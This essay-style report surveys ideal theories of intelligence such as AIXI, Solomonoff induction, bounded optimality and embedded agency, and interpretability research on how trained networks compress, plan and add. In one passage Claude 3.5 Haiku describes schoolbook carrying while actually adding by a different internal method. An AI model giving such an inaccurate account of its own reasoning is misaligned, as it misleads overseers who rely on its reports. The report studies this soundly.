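The theory of NP-completeness increased our understanding even though it solved none of the problems it classifies. Programmers who learn that their problem is NP-complete usually stop looking for a method that is fast and exact in every case, and look for approximations or easier special cases instead. AIXI may be useful in the same way, by showing which kind of perfection is unattainable.

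### Whether the shortcuts are the intelligence

Jacob Cannell, commenting on Soares's essay, argued that intelligence cannot exist without efficient use of resources. He compared AI to computer graphics, where the basic principles are fairly simple but a working system needs a vast number of approximations for particular kinds of scene. Programmers find these approximations by intuition and experiment, and rarely try to prove that one is better than another. If minds are like this, a theory that assumes unlimited computing power leaves out most of what we wanted to explain.

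Nim, which Shannon mentions, shows how much a shortcut can add. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the piles contain 3, 4 and 5 matches, or 011, 100 and 101 in binary. There are two ones in the left column, one in the middle and two on the right. A player who leaves an even number of ones in every column can always win, so the winning move is to take two matches from the pile of three, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

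A full search would find the same move, but it wouldn't reveal the rule. Someone who knows the rule can play with piles of a million matches and understands Nim much better than someone who can only search, which supports Cannell. But we still need the specification to recognise a good shortcut. We know that the rule is correct only because mathematicians have proved that it picks out the same winning positions as a full search.

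Another commenter thought that assuming unlimited computing power had led Soares to the wrong question about diamonds. AIXI can work out everything from a single, maximally detailed model, so it matters what happens when atoms disappear from that model. A limited agent would keep several models and use the detailed one only when the extra precision was worth the time. Its designers would have to keep "carbon atom" in the simple model linked to the right particles in the detailed one. The commenter expected machine-learning researchers to solve this problem in their ordinary work, because any general AI would need such links.

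Soares replied that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because we can leave it unused. He also pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which relied on a great many hand-written rules. Their designers could have said that reasoning was too messy for a neat theory. But Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how quantities depend on one another, and these replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell answered that graphical models had done so in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced expert systems nearly everywhere.

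Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world. He expected the programmer to explain the method, and asked whether Cannell expected to hear instead that it was "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The second answer turned out to be closer to the truth. This counts against Soares's view of what programmers need to know before they can build a capable system, but not against his view of understanding, since programmers who train neural nets are like the horse breeder who gets fast horses without knowing how they run.

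In 2024 MIRI reported that Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals we intend, until people became more intelligent. Analysis that assumed unlimited computing power had evidently not given them the practical tools Soares had hoped for.

### When thinking takes time

In the AIXI model, the environment does not change while the agent computes its next action. Tournament chess has a clock, so a program that used Shannon's full search would run out of time before making its first move and lose every game.

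Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian dealt with this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by looking for the best program instead of the best action. A program has bounded optimality if no other program the same machine can run has higher expected utility in the given environment. The time a program spends thinking counts against it automatically, because the world changes in the meantime.

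One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose it has a quick method that takes one second and reads 60% of addresses correctly, and a careful method that takes four seconds and reads 95%. With no deadline, it should use the careful method. But suppose each letter must leave the machine after either two seconds or six, with equal probability, and the machine can't tell which. The quick method alone still gets 60% of letters right, but the careful method alone now gets only 47.5%, because it never finishes in two seconds. A program that runs the quick method, saves the answer and then runs the careful one gets 77.5%.

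Russell and Subramanian also found a general way to handle unknown deadlines. The machine runs the best one-second method, then the best two-second method, then the best four-second method, doubling the time at each step. These finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If the deadline comes after the first second, the machine has already finished a method that used more than a quarter of the available time. On a machine four times as fast, the program would therefore do at least as well as one that knew the deadline in advance and ran on the original machine.

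Bounded optimality also stops the regress of thinking about whether to think, because the designer compares whole programs in advance. It is a more realistic specification than AIXI, but it only defines what would make a program the best for a given machine. For anything as complicated as ordinary life, nobody knows how to find that program.

### Uncertainty about the results of reasoning

Suppose someone offers us a bet that costs £2 and pays £10 if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7. We can't calculate the digit, so it seems sensible to give a 7 a 10% chance, value the bet at £1 and decline. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. The digit follows from the definition of pi, and a consistent reasoner must be certain of everything that follows logically from what it is certain of. The probability therefore has to be 0 or 1, and we can't find out which without calculating the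 digit.

An ideal reasoner of this kind would also have no reason to think, because it already knows every result.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for reasoners that are still working out which mathematical statements are true. They imagined a market where a share in a statement pays £1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to it. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

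Suppose the reasoner sets a price of 30p on each statement of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", for an endless series of digits it hasn't calculated yet. A trader could sell it a share in each statement at that price, with each share paying £1 if the statement is true. About one in ten will be true, so the trader will pay out 10p per share on average and keep 20p. To prevent this, the reasoner has to lower its prices to about 10p, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. Once it has calculated a digit, the price of that statement moves to £1 or nothing.

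Garrabrant and colleagues also described a program that meets the standard. Unlike AIXI, it could run on a computer, but it is far too slow to use. They proved that its prices eventually become sensible, but not how soon. This is a good result for Soares's approach, because researchers who had been unsure what good reasoning under such uncertainty meant now had an exact answer. But the result doesn't explain how a mathematician guesses that a theorem is true before proving it.

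More recent ideal theories still have this gap. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that step-by-step reasoning gives an agent more computation but no new observations. Its ideal agent therefore gains nothing from such reasoning, although an imperfect predictor may gain a lot.

### Agents inside the world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can damage the player's brain. A real agent is embedded, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world.

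In the standard example of what can go wrong, AIXI controls a robot that carries the computer on which AIXI runs. AIXI can learn that anvils crush other machines, but none of its hypotheses include the calculation that chooses its actions. It can't represent the possibility that a falling anvil would change or stop that calculation, so it might drop one on its own computer to see what happens.

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Garrabrant describe a different failure that could affect an agent that knows its own program. The agent can take either $5 or $10, and it decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it finds a proof that taking the $10 would get it nothing, it takes the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is then true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The proof therefore involves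 no contradiction, and a theorem in logic implies that some agents of this kind would find it.

The simplest way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter showed that this can fail even in a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. A person would notice the pattern within a few turns, but for some sequences of actions the predictor never settles on the right answer, and the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards falls toward zero.

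The failure may never happen in practice. An adversary has to choose the actions, no computer program can generate them, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. The predictor's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1, and Wyeth and Hutter also proved that rescaling them to add up to exactly 1 fixes the problem in every environment that involves no chance.

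Wyeth and Hutter prefer an earlier design that gives AIXI a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. A program that asked what it was about to print and then printed the opposite would make any fixed answer wrong, so the device may answer such questions at random. AIXI can then include agents like itself among its hypotheses. A computer can approach the answers of one such oracle over time. But the design still assumes unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation.

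*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this work with agents that are uncertain about their own future actions and treat each choice as evidence about the world they are in. Suppose two identical agents must each decide whether to cooperate, and each would do better by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. Agents that ignore the similarity will defect, but the paper's agents each expect their copy to make the same choice, so they cooperate and both do better than if both had defected.

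Treating actions as evidence can also make the problem of dogmatic priors worse. An agent may believe that breaking a habit would in itself show that it lives in a world with low rewards, and so never break the habit. The paper lists other difficulties: the agents are incomputable, they can predict one another consistently only if they all use the same oracle, and nobody yet knows how such an agent could safely rewrite its own program.

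Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, focused on the agent's size. Their example of a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells could be an agent, and the rest of the grid would always be larger than that patch.

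They scored agents by how much their behaviour kept changing in ways they could learn to predict, and proved that an agent with limited capacity does worse if it ever stops learning. This result follows partly from the score, which rewards continual change. In their experiments, standard nonlinear deep neural networks struggled to keep learning, while simpler linear networks did better and improved as they got larger. AIXI can't have trouble continuing to learn in this way, because it has room for every hypothesis from the start.

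### Wyeth's standards for a useful theory

Wyeth has also proposed three standards for judging whether a theory of intelligence is useful in practice. The theory should be robust, so that arbitrary choices in its definitions don't matter much. An agent that follows the theory should be able to learn from experience what the theory doesn't specify. The theory should also have a continuous version, in which small adjustments produce small changes in performance, because nearly all modern machine learning works by making such adjustments.

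Wyeth thinks Solomonoff induction does very well by these standards. The choice of reference machine soon stops mattering, and training a language model by adjusting it after each error in predicting the next word can be seen as a continuous version of Solomonoff induction. AIXI does less well because a bad reference machine can ruin it, although Wyeth suspects a long record of past experience would help.

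Wyeth is more doubtful about theories for agents whose decision procedures others can read or copy. He thinks one of these theories may well be correct, but he knows of no practical use for any of them and expects them to outperform simpler theories only in a narrow range of cases. He rates theories of the best physical agent lowest, because the best program for one computer may not even run on another. He applies this criticism to bounded optimality too.

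Wyeth admits he may be biased, because he fears that the problem of building safe AI can't be solved in time if these harder theories are necessary. His standards also measure whether a theory helps engineers rather than whether it is correct. If brains used a method that no one could train by small adjustments, the theory describing it would fail his third standard even though it correctly explained how brains work.

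The standards do explain why a less general theory can be more useful. Wyeth's example is the Markov decision process, a model in which the future depends only on the present situation and the agent's next action. The model is much narrower than AIXI, but its assumption is exactly true of many games and made most practical reinforcement learning algorithms possible.

### The dispute over Bayesian psychology

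Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised researchers who explain behaviour by showing that it matches the best possible inference from the evidence. They argued that much of this work ignored both how the mind carries out the inference and people's actual surroundings. They compared it to behaviourism, which also tried to explain behaviour without describing what happens inside the head.

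They also pointed out that the inference itself is simple, so most of a model's success depends on which hypotheses and starting weights the researcher chooses. A researcher who can choose them after seeing the data can make the model fit many different results.

Nick Chater, Noah Goodman and other leading Bayesians replied that no such fundamentalists existed. They said they used ideal models to find out what problem the mind is solving, as Marr had recommended, and that many of them were also studying algorithms and the brain. Jones and Love answered that modellers should state which parts of their models are meant as claims about the mind.

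In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to make everyday predictions, such as how long a man who is now 18 will live, or how much money a film will make in total, given what it has made so far. For most of the questions, the typical answer was close to the best prediction that someone could make from the full range of real lifespans or box-office figures. This does not by itself show that people carry this knowledge in their heads and reason from it correctly.

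Two years later, Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that a much simpler method could produce similar results. Suppose each person remembers only two or so examples, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and picks the lowest one above the number in the question. Individual answers will often be poor, but different people remember different examples, so the typical answer across a large group can come close to the ideal. The typical answer doesn't show how much individuals' answers vary, so researchers have to look at that variation to tell the two explanations apart.

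## What is known about how trained neural networks work

Researchers can read every number in an artificial neural network, change any of them and run it again, whereas psychologists cannot record every neuron and have to infer from people's answers how they make predictions. Researchers also know exactly how the network was trained, but they still can't explain most of what it does.

### A known recipe and an unknown product

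The method for training a network fits on a page. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients. There is an architecture, which is the arrangement of the units and their connections, and a set of data. There is also a score, the loss, for how badly the network does on the data, and a rule for adjusting the connection strengths. In its simplest form, the rule is:

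new strength = old strength − step size × slope of the loss

The smallest possible network has one connection, which multiplies its input by a strength w. Suppose w starts at 1 and the network should turn 2 into 6. It outputs 2, so the squared error is 16, and the slope of the error with respect to w is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the rule raises w to 1.8, and the output becomes 3.6. The next step raises w to 2.28 and the output to 4.56. After enough steps, w is very close to 3, the value that turns 2 into 6.

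A language model learns in the same way. It outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is 1 bit if it gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 3 bits for 1/8, and so on. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion connection strengths, and training adjusts all of them together.

Simon and colleagues conclude that trained networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything about them is hidden, since engineers can record the strength of every connection at every step of training. A list of GPT-3's 175 billion connection strengths doesn't explain how the model answers a question, just as a list of the atoms in a cash register doesn't explain how the register adds.

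In 2012 a commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence* wrote of intelligence, "We don't know how it works. If we did, we'd have already built AI." Read strictly, the comment means only that people who understood intelligence would already have built AI, so the capable systems engineers have built since don't contradict it. The claim was still doubtful, because someone who understood intelligence perfectly in 2012 might not have had a powerful enough computer. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2012 about seven months.

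The commenter also seems to have assumed, wrongly, that a lack of understanding was holding AI back. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don't even understand intelligence?* that AI progress has needed little understanding of intelligence, and that natural selection produced human intelligence without any. Building a capable system therefore doesn't prove that its builders understand it.

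### From predicting words to weighing programs

We can learn about a trained network without examining its internals by working out what its training rewards. Hutter and several colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a network trained to predict the next token approximates Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing every program that fits the data. Their argument has three steps.

Predicting well is the same as compressing well. A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor by giving shorter codes to more likely symbols. If a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the code takes about 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits. That is also the model's loss on the sentence, so training a model to reduce its loss trains it to compress.

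A network trained on data from many sources has to infer which source a sequence came from. Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Among sequences that begin with two heads, the next toss is heads about 76% of the time, so a network that minimises its loss will give heads a probability of about 76%. A Bayesian who started with equal confidence in the two coins would give the same probability. The network's connection strengths no longer change after training, so it has to do this inference while processing the sequence.

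Finally, we can replace the two coins with all computer programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) noted that if we feed random bits to a universal machine as programs, each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of appearing. The machine's outputs therefore appear with the frequencies given by Solomonoff's weights. A network that learned to predict these outputs perfectly would make the same predictions as Solomonoff induction.

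Perfect learning would require unlimited data, a network large enough to represent the answer and a training method that always finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues called the assumptions about the network and the training method unrealistic. They also had to limit the programs' length and running time. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so they used a simple statistical model to choose programs instead, which produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that this kind of change amounts to choosing a different universal machine.

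The step from there to real language models is less exact. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), Genewein, Grau-Moya, Hutter and two colleagues argue that text, code and mathematics come from so many different processes that training on them resembles training on a varied, though heavily biased, collection of programs. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Wan and Mei argue that ordinary training on text already approximates Solomonoff's weights.

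### Evidence from compression

If language models had learned only facts about language, they should be useless for compressing pictures. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion connection strengths that had learned mainly from text. They cut photographs into small grey patches and speech recordings into short pieces, and gave the model both as plain strings of bytes. Chinchilla compressed the pictures to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, managed 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for audio, managed 30.3%. (The 2026 review gives 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, which is still ahead of both formats.)

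Small networks trained only on Wikipedia could not do this. One with 3.2 million connection strengths compressed text to 17% of its size but made the pictures more than twice as large. Chinchilla must therefore have learned ways to find patterns that also work on data very unlike its training text.

These figures leave out the size of the model, which anyone decompressing the file would also need. Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion connection strengths, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the model takes up 14 gigabytes, so the total came to 14 times the original. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, found that much smaller networks can match standard compressors even when their own size is included, but that they do poorly on kinds of data they weren't trained on. Counting the finished model may be too harsh, since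 the sender could transmit the short training program instead and let the receiver repeat the training.

Grau-Moya and colleagues could make a more exact comparison because the best possible prediction is known for some of their sources. In these sources, each symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols just before it, and context tree weighting, the method in the Monte Carlo version of AIXI, predicts them optimally. The networks they trained included Transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time. Large versions of both made nearly the same predictions as the optimal method. Large Transformers trained on the outputs of random programs also did better on other tasks, which suggests that they had learned generally useful patterns.

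### Where the comparison breaks down

The networks in that experiment had trained on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the Transformers failed badly, while context tree weighting continued to predict optimally. On the shorter sequences, the Transformers and context tree weighting had behaved almost identically, as the column adder and the tape machine do, but the Transformers' failure on the longer ones showed that the two worked differently.

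Theory also suggests that a network can be close to the ideal predictor on average and still predict badly in some worlds. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied a predictor whose loss is only slightly higher than the ideal predictor's. Suppose the ideal predictor gives a certain opening string a probability of one in a million. A network could copy the ideal predictor everywhere else but guess at random for 10,000 digits after that opening. This would add at most 0.01 bits to its average loss, too little to notice during training. But in a world that always begins with that string, the network would guess at random for all 10,000 digits, while the ideal predictor might make only a few mistakes.

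The extra error stays small when averaged over all worlds according to their weights. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models can do very well on standard tests but badly in rare situations. The result also supports adding more examples of rare but important tasks to the training data. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), however, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg found in 2018 that no approximation a computer can run keeps any of the properties that make Solomonoff induction optimal.

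Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, deny that language models approximate Solomonoff induction at all. They note that an ordinary file compressor also favours simple patterns, such as repeated strings, without considering any programs. We would therefore expect good compression from a Solomonoff predictor, but also from many other systems.

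Researchers tested 26 versions of language models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion connection strengths, on sequences of digits generated by short programs. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that averages over many hypotheses and gives this code a tenth of the total weight can fall at most 3.32 bits behind it, because log₂ 10 is 3.32. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code and the median model was 36.5 bits behind, so the median model had given the actual digits a probability about 100 billion times lower than the code had.

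This is strong evidence that most of the models were not averaging over hypotheses as the theory requires, but weaker evidence against the best ones. Over 256 digits, the three closest models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as we would expect from a predictor that gives the code a smaller weight, between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8,000. The theory does not require the weight to be a tenth. The models had also learned from human text, in which long strings of digits from tiny programs are rare, so Li and Teng's result would lead us to expect poor predictions here.

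A Bayesian's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make later, because if it expects to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. The 2026 review reports that Falck and colleagues tested leading language models for this property and found systematic violations. In response, the review argues that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network.

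Researchers have also looked for reasons why training would favour short programs. Engineers often penalise large connection strengths. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for increasingly complex tasks, the best network under a suitable penalty of this kind compresses the data about as well as the shortest program could. But training may not find that network. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) designed a loss that favours a simple, general solution to an algorithmic task, and found that standard training methods failed to reach that solution from a random start.

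Even a complete proof that language models approximate Solomonoff induction would establish only which probabilities a well-trained model should produce, not how it computes them. The proof also would not cover actions, because a model that has only read records of experts at work may not learn what its own actions cause. For example, if doctors give a drug only to very sick patients, the records will show that patients who take it often die, and a model could wrongly conclude that the drug kills them.

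### Tracking a hidden state

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained network computes. They usually begin with small networks and simple data, for which they know what an ideal predictor would compute. In 2020, DeepMind researchers studied an LSTM trained on coin tosses and found that its internal state matched that of an exact Bayesian predictor, which only needs to count the heads and tails so far.

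*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a harder case, in which a hidden machine with three states printed symbols at random, with probabilities that depended on its state. An observer who sees only the symbols can never be sure which state the machine is in, but can assign a probability to each. The probabilities add up to 1, so we can draw them as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

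The researchers trained a small Transformer to predict the next symbol, without giving it any information about the states. They then fitted a linear formula to turn the 64 numbers in the Transformer's internal state into a point in the triangle. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal.

A second machine printed two random bits, followed by a 1 if the bits differed and a 0 if they matched, then repeated the process. Different beliefs about this machine's state can lead an observer to the same prediction for the next symbol. The Transformer still represented these beliefs differently, with the information spread over several layers. This makes sense because beliefs that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol may lead to different predictions for later ones.

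This finding is the closest of any about trained networks to the ideal theories, because a Bayesian predictor also tracks probabilities for hidden causes. But the Transformer tracked three possible states of one machine, whereas Solomonoff induction weighs every program. The experiment also doesn't show how the network updates these probabilities, or that it uses the information the formula extracts.

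### Looking ahead in chess and in verse

A program that searches for good chess moves looks ahead, but it is less obvious what a network does when it plays without a search program. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained Transformers on Stockfish's evaluations of about 530 million positions from 10 million games. The largest network had 270 million connection strengths. It played strongly and solved difficult puzzles by producing evaluations directly. It had never seen most of the test positions, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

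*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network from a different program, Leela Chess Zero, with its search turned off. This network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers collected about 22,000 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network could not. They then replaced the numbers for one square at a time with those from a slightly different position, and measured how much the network's choice of move changed.

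Changing most squares made little difference, but in many puzzles, changing the square where the player's second move would land did serious damage, even though no piece might move there for two more turns. Parts of the network also carried information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. A probe of the network's internal state identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line of play.

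This partly resembles the planning in Shannon's full search and in AIXI's formula, where a move's value depends on the moves that can follow it. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which one line was clearly best, and they did not show that the network compares many lines or works backward from their ends. The network also has a fixed number of layers, so it can't search further when a position is harder.

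Researchers at Anthropic found a similar kind of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute had 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or idea. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

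In one test, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" by writing a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". Across 25 poems, adding a feature for a word made the line end with that word about 70% of the time.

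The model picked the ending of a line before writing the words that led to it, so a network trained to predict one token at a time can still plan several words ahead. This is goal-directed behavior in the ordinary sense. But Lindsey and colleagues did not find the model multiplying the value of each ending by its probability, as it would have to for this to be an example of expected utility.

### Adding without an algorithm

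Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by a different method from either of this report's two adding machines. One group of features estimated the answer at roughly 92. Another group worked out the exact last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the only number ending in 5 near the estimate.

When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the carrying method that children learn at school. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned how to add. The last-digit feature was also active in quite different tasks, such as working out when a volume of a scientific journal was published.

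In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme version of this in several other models, including Llama 3. They located the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic by replacing the activity of one part at a time and checking whether the answer changed. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion connection strengths, about 1.5% of the units in each of the relevant layers were enough for most of the model's accuracy on arithmetic.

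Most of these units followed a simple rule. One might respond when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and another when the first number is even or falls in a certain range. Each unit makes a set of possible answers more likely rather than computing the answer itself, and the correct answer usually gets the most support. When the researchers switched off the units whose rules applied to a given problem, the model's accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number of other units.

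None of this looks much like the ideal theories. An ideal predictor that favours short programs should soon settle on the rule for addition, because it is very short, and then get every sum right. The models instead use many overlapping rules that work for most of the sums in their training data. Training favours any change that reduces the loss, and each partial rule reduces it a little, so the network can keep improving without finding the short program.

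### The theorem that general agents contain world models

These studies each examined one ability in one or a few networks. By contrast, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues show that for any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, someone could recover a model of its environment from its choices alone.

Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch 70% of the time. We offer the agent a choice of two goals. Both require pulling the lever 100 times, but in one the hatch must open at most 60 times, and in the other it must open more than 60 times. The agent has to show its choice by its first action. A good agent will choose "more than 60". We then repeat the offer with higher numbers, and at about 70 the agent will switch to "at most". We can estimate how likely the hatch is to open from the point at which the agent switches, even if we have never seen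 the lever. We can do the same for every action in every situation.

The proof assumes that the environment has a limited number of situations, that its rules never change, and that the agent can always see which situation it is in and can get from any situation to any other. It also assumes that the agent's chance of success is close to the best possible for every goal of a given length, including these artificial either-or goals. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the goals get longer. The theorem guarantees nothing for an agent that pursues only immediate goals, because such an agent may do well without being able to predict anything further ahead. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents whose choices are partly random.

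Richens and colleagues conclude that any truly general agent must have learned a model of the world. This is right if "model" means information that we could extract by asking the agent enough questions. It doesn't follow that the agent has a part that represents the world, or that it consults such a part before acting. By this definition, Ned Block's machine, which looks up every response in an enormous table, would also contain a world model if its table were good enough.

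The theorem therefore gives interpretability researchers a reason to look for world models, but doesn't show what they will find. In one network, trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, they found an internal representation of which pieces were on which squares.

### How much of a model these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they had traced only a small part of what the model was doing. In a companion study of a smaller model, their readable substitute for the model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that interpretability was still largely a qualitative science, relying more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. They also noted that the field had recently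 split between researchers who want a full explanation of networks and those who mainly want useful ways to intervene in them.

The best explanations so far are of very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112. They found that it turned each number into an angle on a circle and combined the angles, much as we can add five hours to nine o'clock by turning the hour hand. It did this on several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each.

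This explanation passes all three tests from the beginning of the report. It predicts failures, since two answers close together on every circle should be easy to confuse. It also predicts the effect of changing a part, and the researchers confirmed that removing one of the important circles harmed the network while removing everything else did not. Finally, a programmer could use the description to write an adder without training anything.

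Explanations of larger models do less well. They are best at predicting the effects of a change. For example, researchers can add a feature for "green" and the model will write a line that ends in "green". But this method worked in about 70% of cases, and nobody has explained the failures.

Researchers can sometimes predict how a model will fail. If Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, then when the correct answer is 95, an error in the estimate should give 85 or 105, and an error in the last digit should give an answer such as 94 or 96. A column adder that forgot to carry would also answer 85, so researchers would need to compare errors on many sums to tell the two methods apart. Nobody can make such predictions for most of what the model does, such as judging an argument or finding a fault in a program.

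No explanation of a large model comes close to passing the rebuilding test. For example, knowing that a chess network represents a move two turns ahead isn't enough to write a program that plays as well as the network does without searching. Training another network doesn't count as rebuilding, because it doesn't start from a description of how the first one works.

### Whether deep learning will have a theory

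Researchers can also look for laws that describe how training shapes networks, rather than taking trained networks apart. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of this kind is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics" because they expect it to resemble the branches of physics that describe large numbers of interacting parts by their averages. They compare studying training to studying how an animal evolved, which helps make sense of its anatomy.

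Some theoretical work on neural networks is already useful to engineers. The best step size for training usually depends on how many units each layer has, so one found on a small network may not suit a large one, and finding it by trial and error on the large network is expensive. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network so that the best step size stays almost the same however many units each layer has. Engineers can now find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

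Other evidence comes from regularities that nobody has fully explained. As engineers add data, computing power or connections, a network's loss falls along a smooth curve, which lets them forecast how well a larger model will predict. Networks with different designs also tend to become alike. For example, two image generators with different architectures can produce almost the same picture when they start from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that two networks can seem more or less alike internally depending on the measure researchers use.

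Sceptics point out that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that some of the phenomena to be explained emerged only in the last few years, as networks grew much larger, and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. This is a fair reason to keep trying, but it isn't evidence that a theory exists. A clearer test would be to predict, before training any models, how steeply the loss will fall with more data or computing power. Simon and colleagues accept that no current theory can do this reliably for realistic networks, but they expect major progress within ten years.

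Another objection is that a theory of averages would be too coarse to explain a model's reasoning or behavior, and Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology, and they relate the three to Marr's levels. A successful theory might explain why networks learn partial rules for arithmetic before general ones, but researchers would still have to examine the inside of a particular network to find out which rules it uses.

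Some researchers think that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues consider it more likely that people and AI will find it together, though others may reasonably doubt this. They also argue that, whoever finds the theory, people need an explanation they can follow if they are to oversee AI systems without simply trusting what those systems tell them.

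## Whether a central mechanism is still undiscovered

Interpretability researchers study existing neural networks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how brains learn, doesn't expect them to find the central mechanism of intelligence there, because he thinks language models lack it. Some writers think researchers have known the main parts for years, and others think intelligence has no central mechanism.

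### Byrnes's argument for a simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes starts from the fact that groups of people build billion-dollar companies and fly to the moon without outside help. If people were like the AI systems of 2025, he writes, they could do only narrow parts of such projects, and something like angels would have to keep assigning them tasks.

He concludes that people have a learning algorithm that language models lack. He gives four reasons for thinking that it is fairly simple and still unknown:

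- The cortex is nearly uniform. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and it starts life with more or less random connections.
- The human genome is small, so the design of the brain must be compact. Not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees.
- One brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which helped anyone on the savanna. Someone who wants to control an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, and nobody has to breed a new kind of human first.
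- Neuroscientists have no agreed theory of what the layers of the cortex do.

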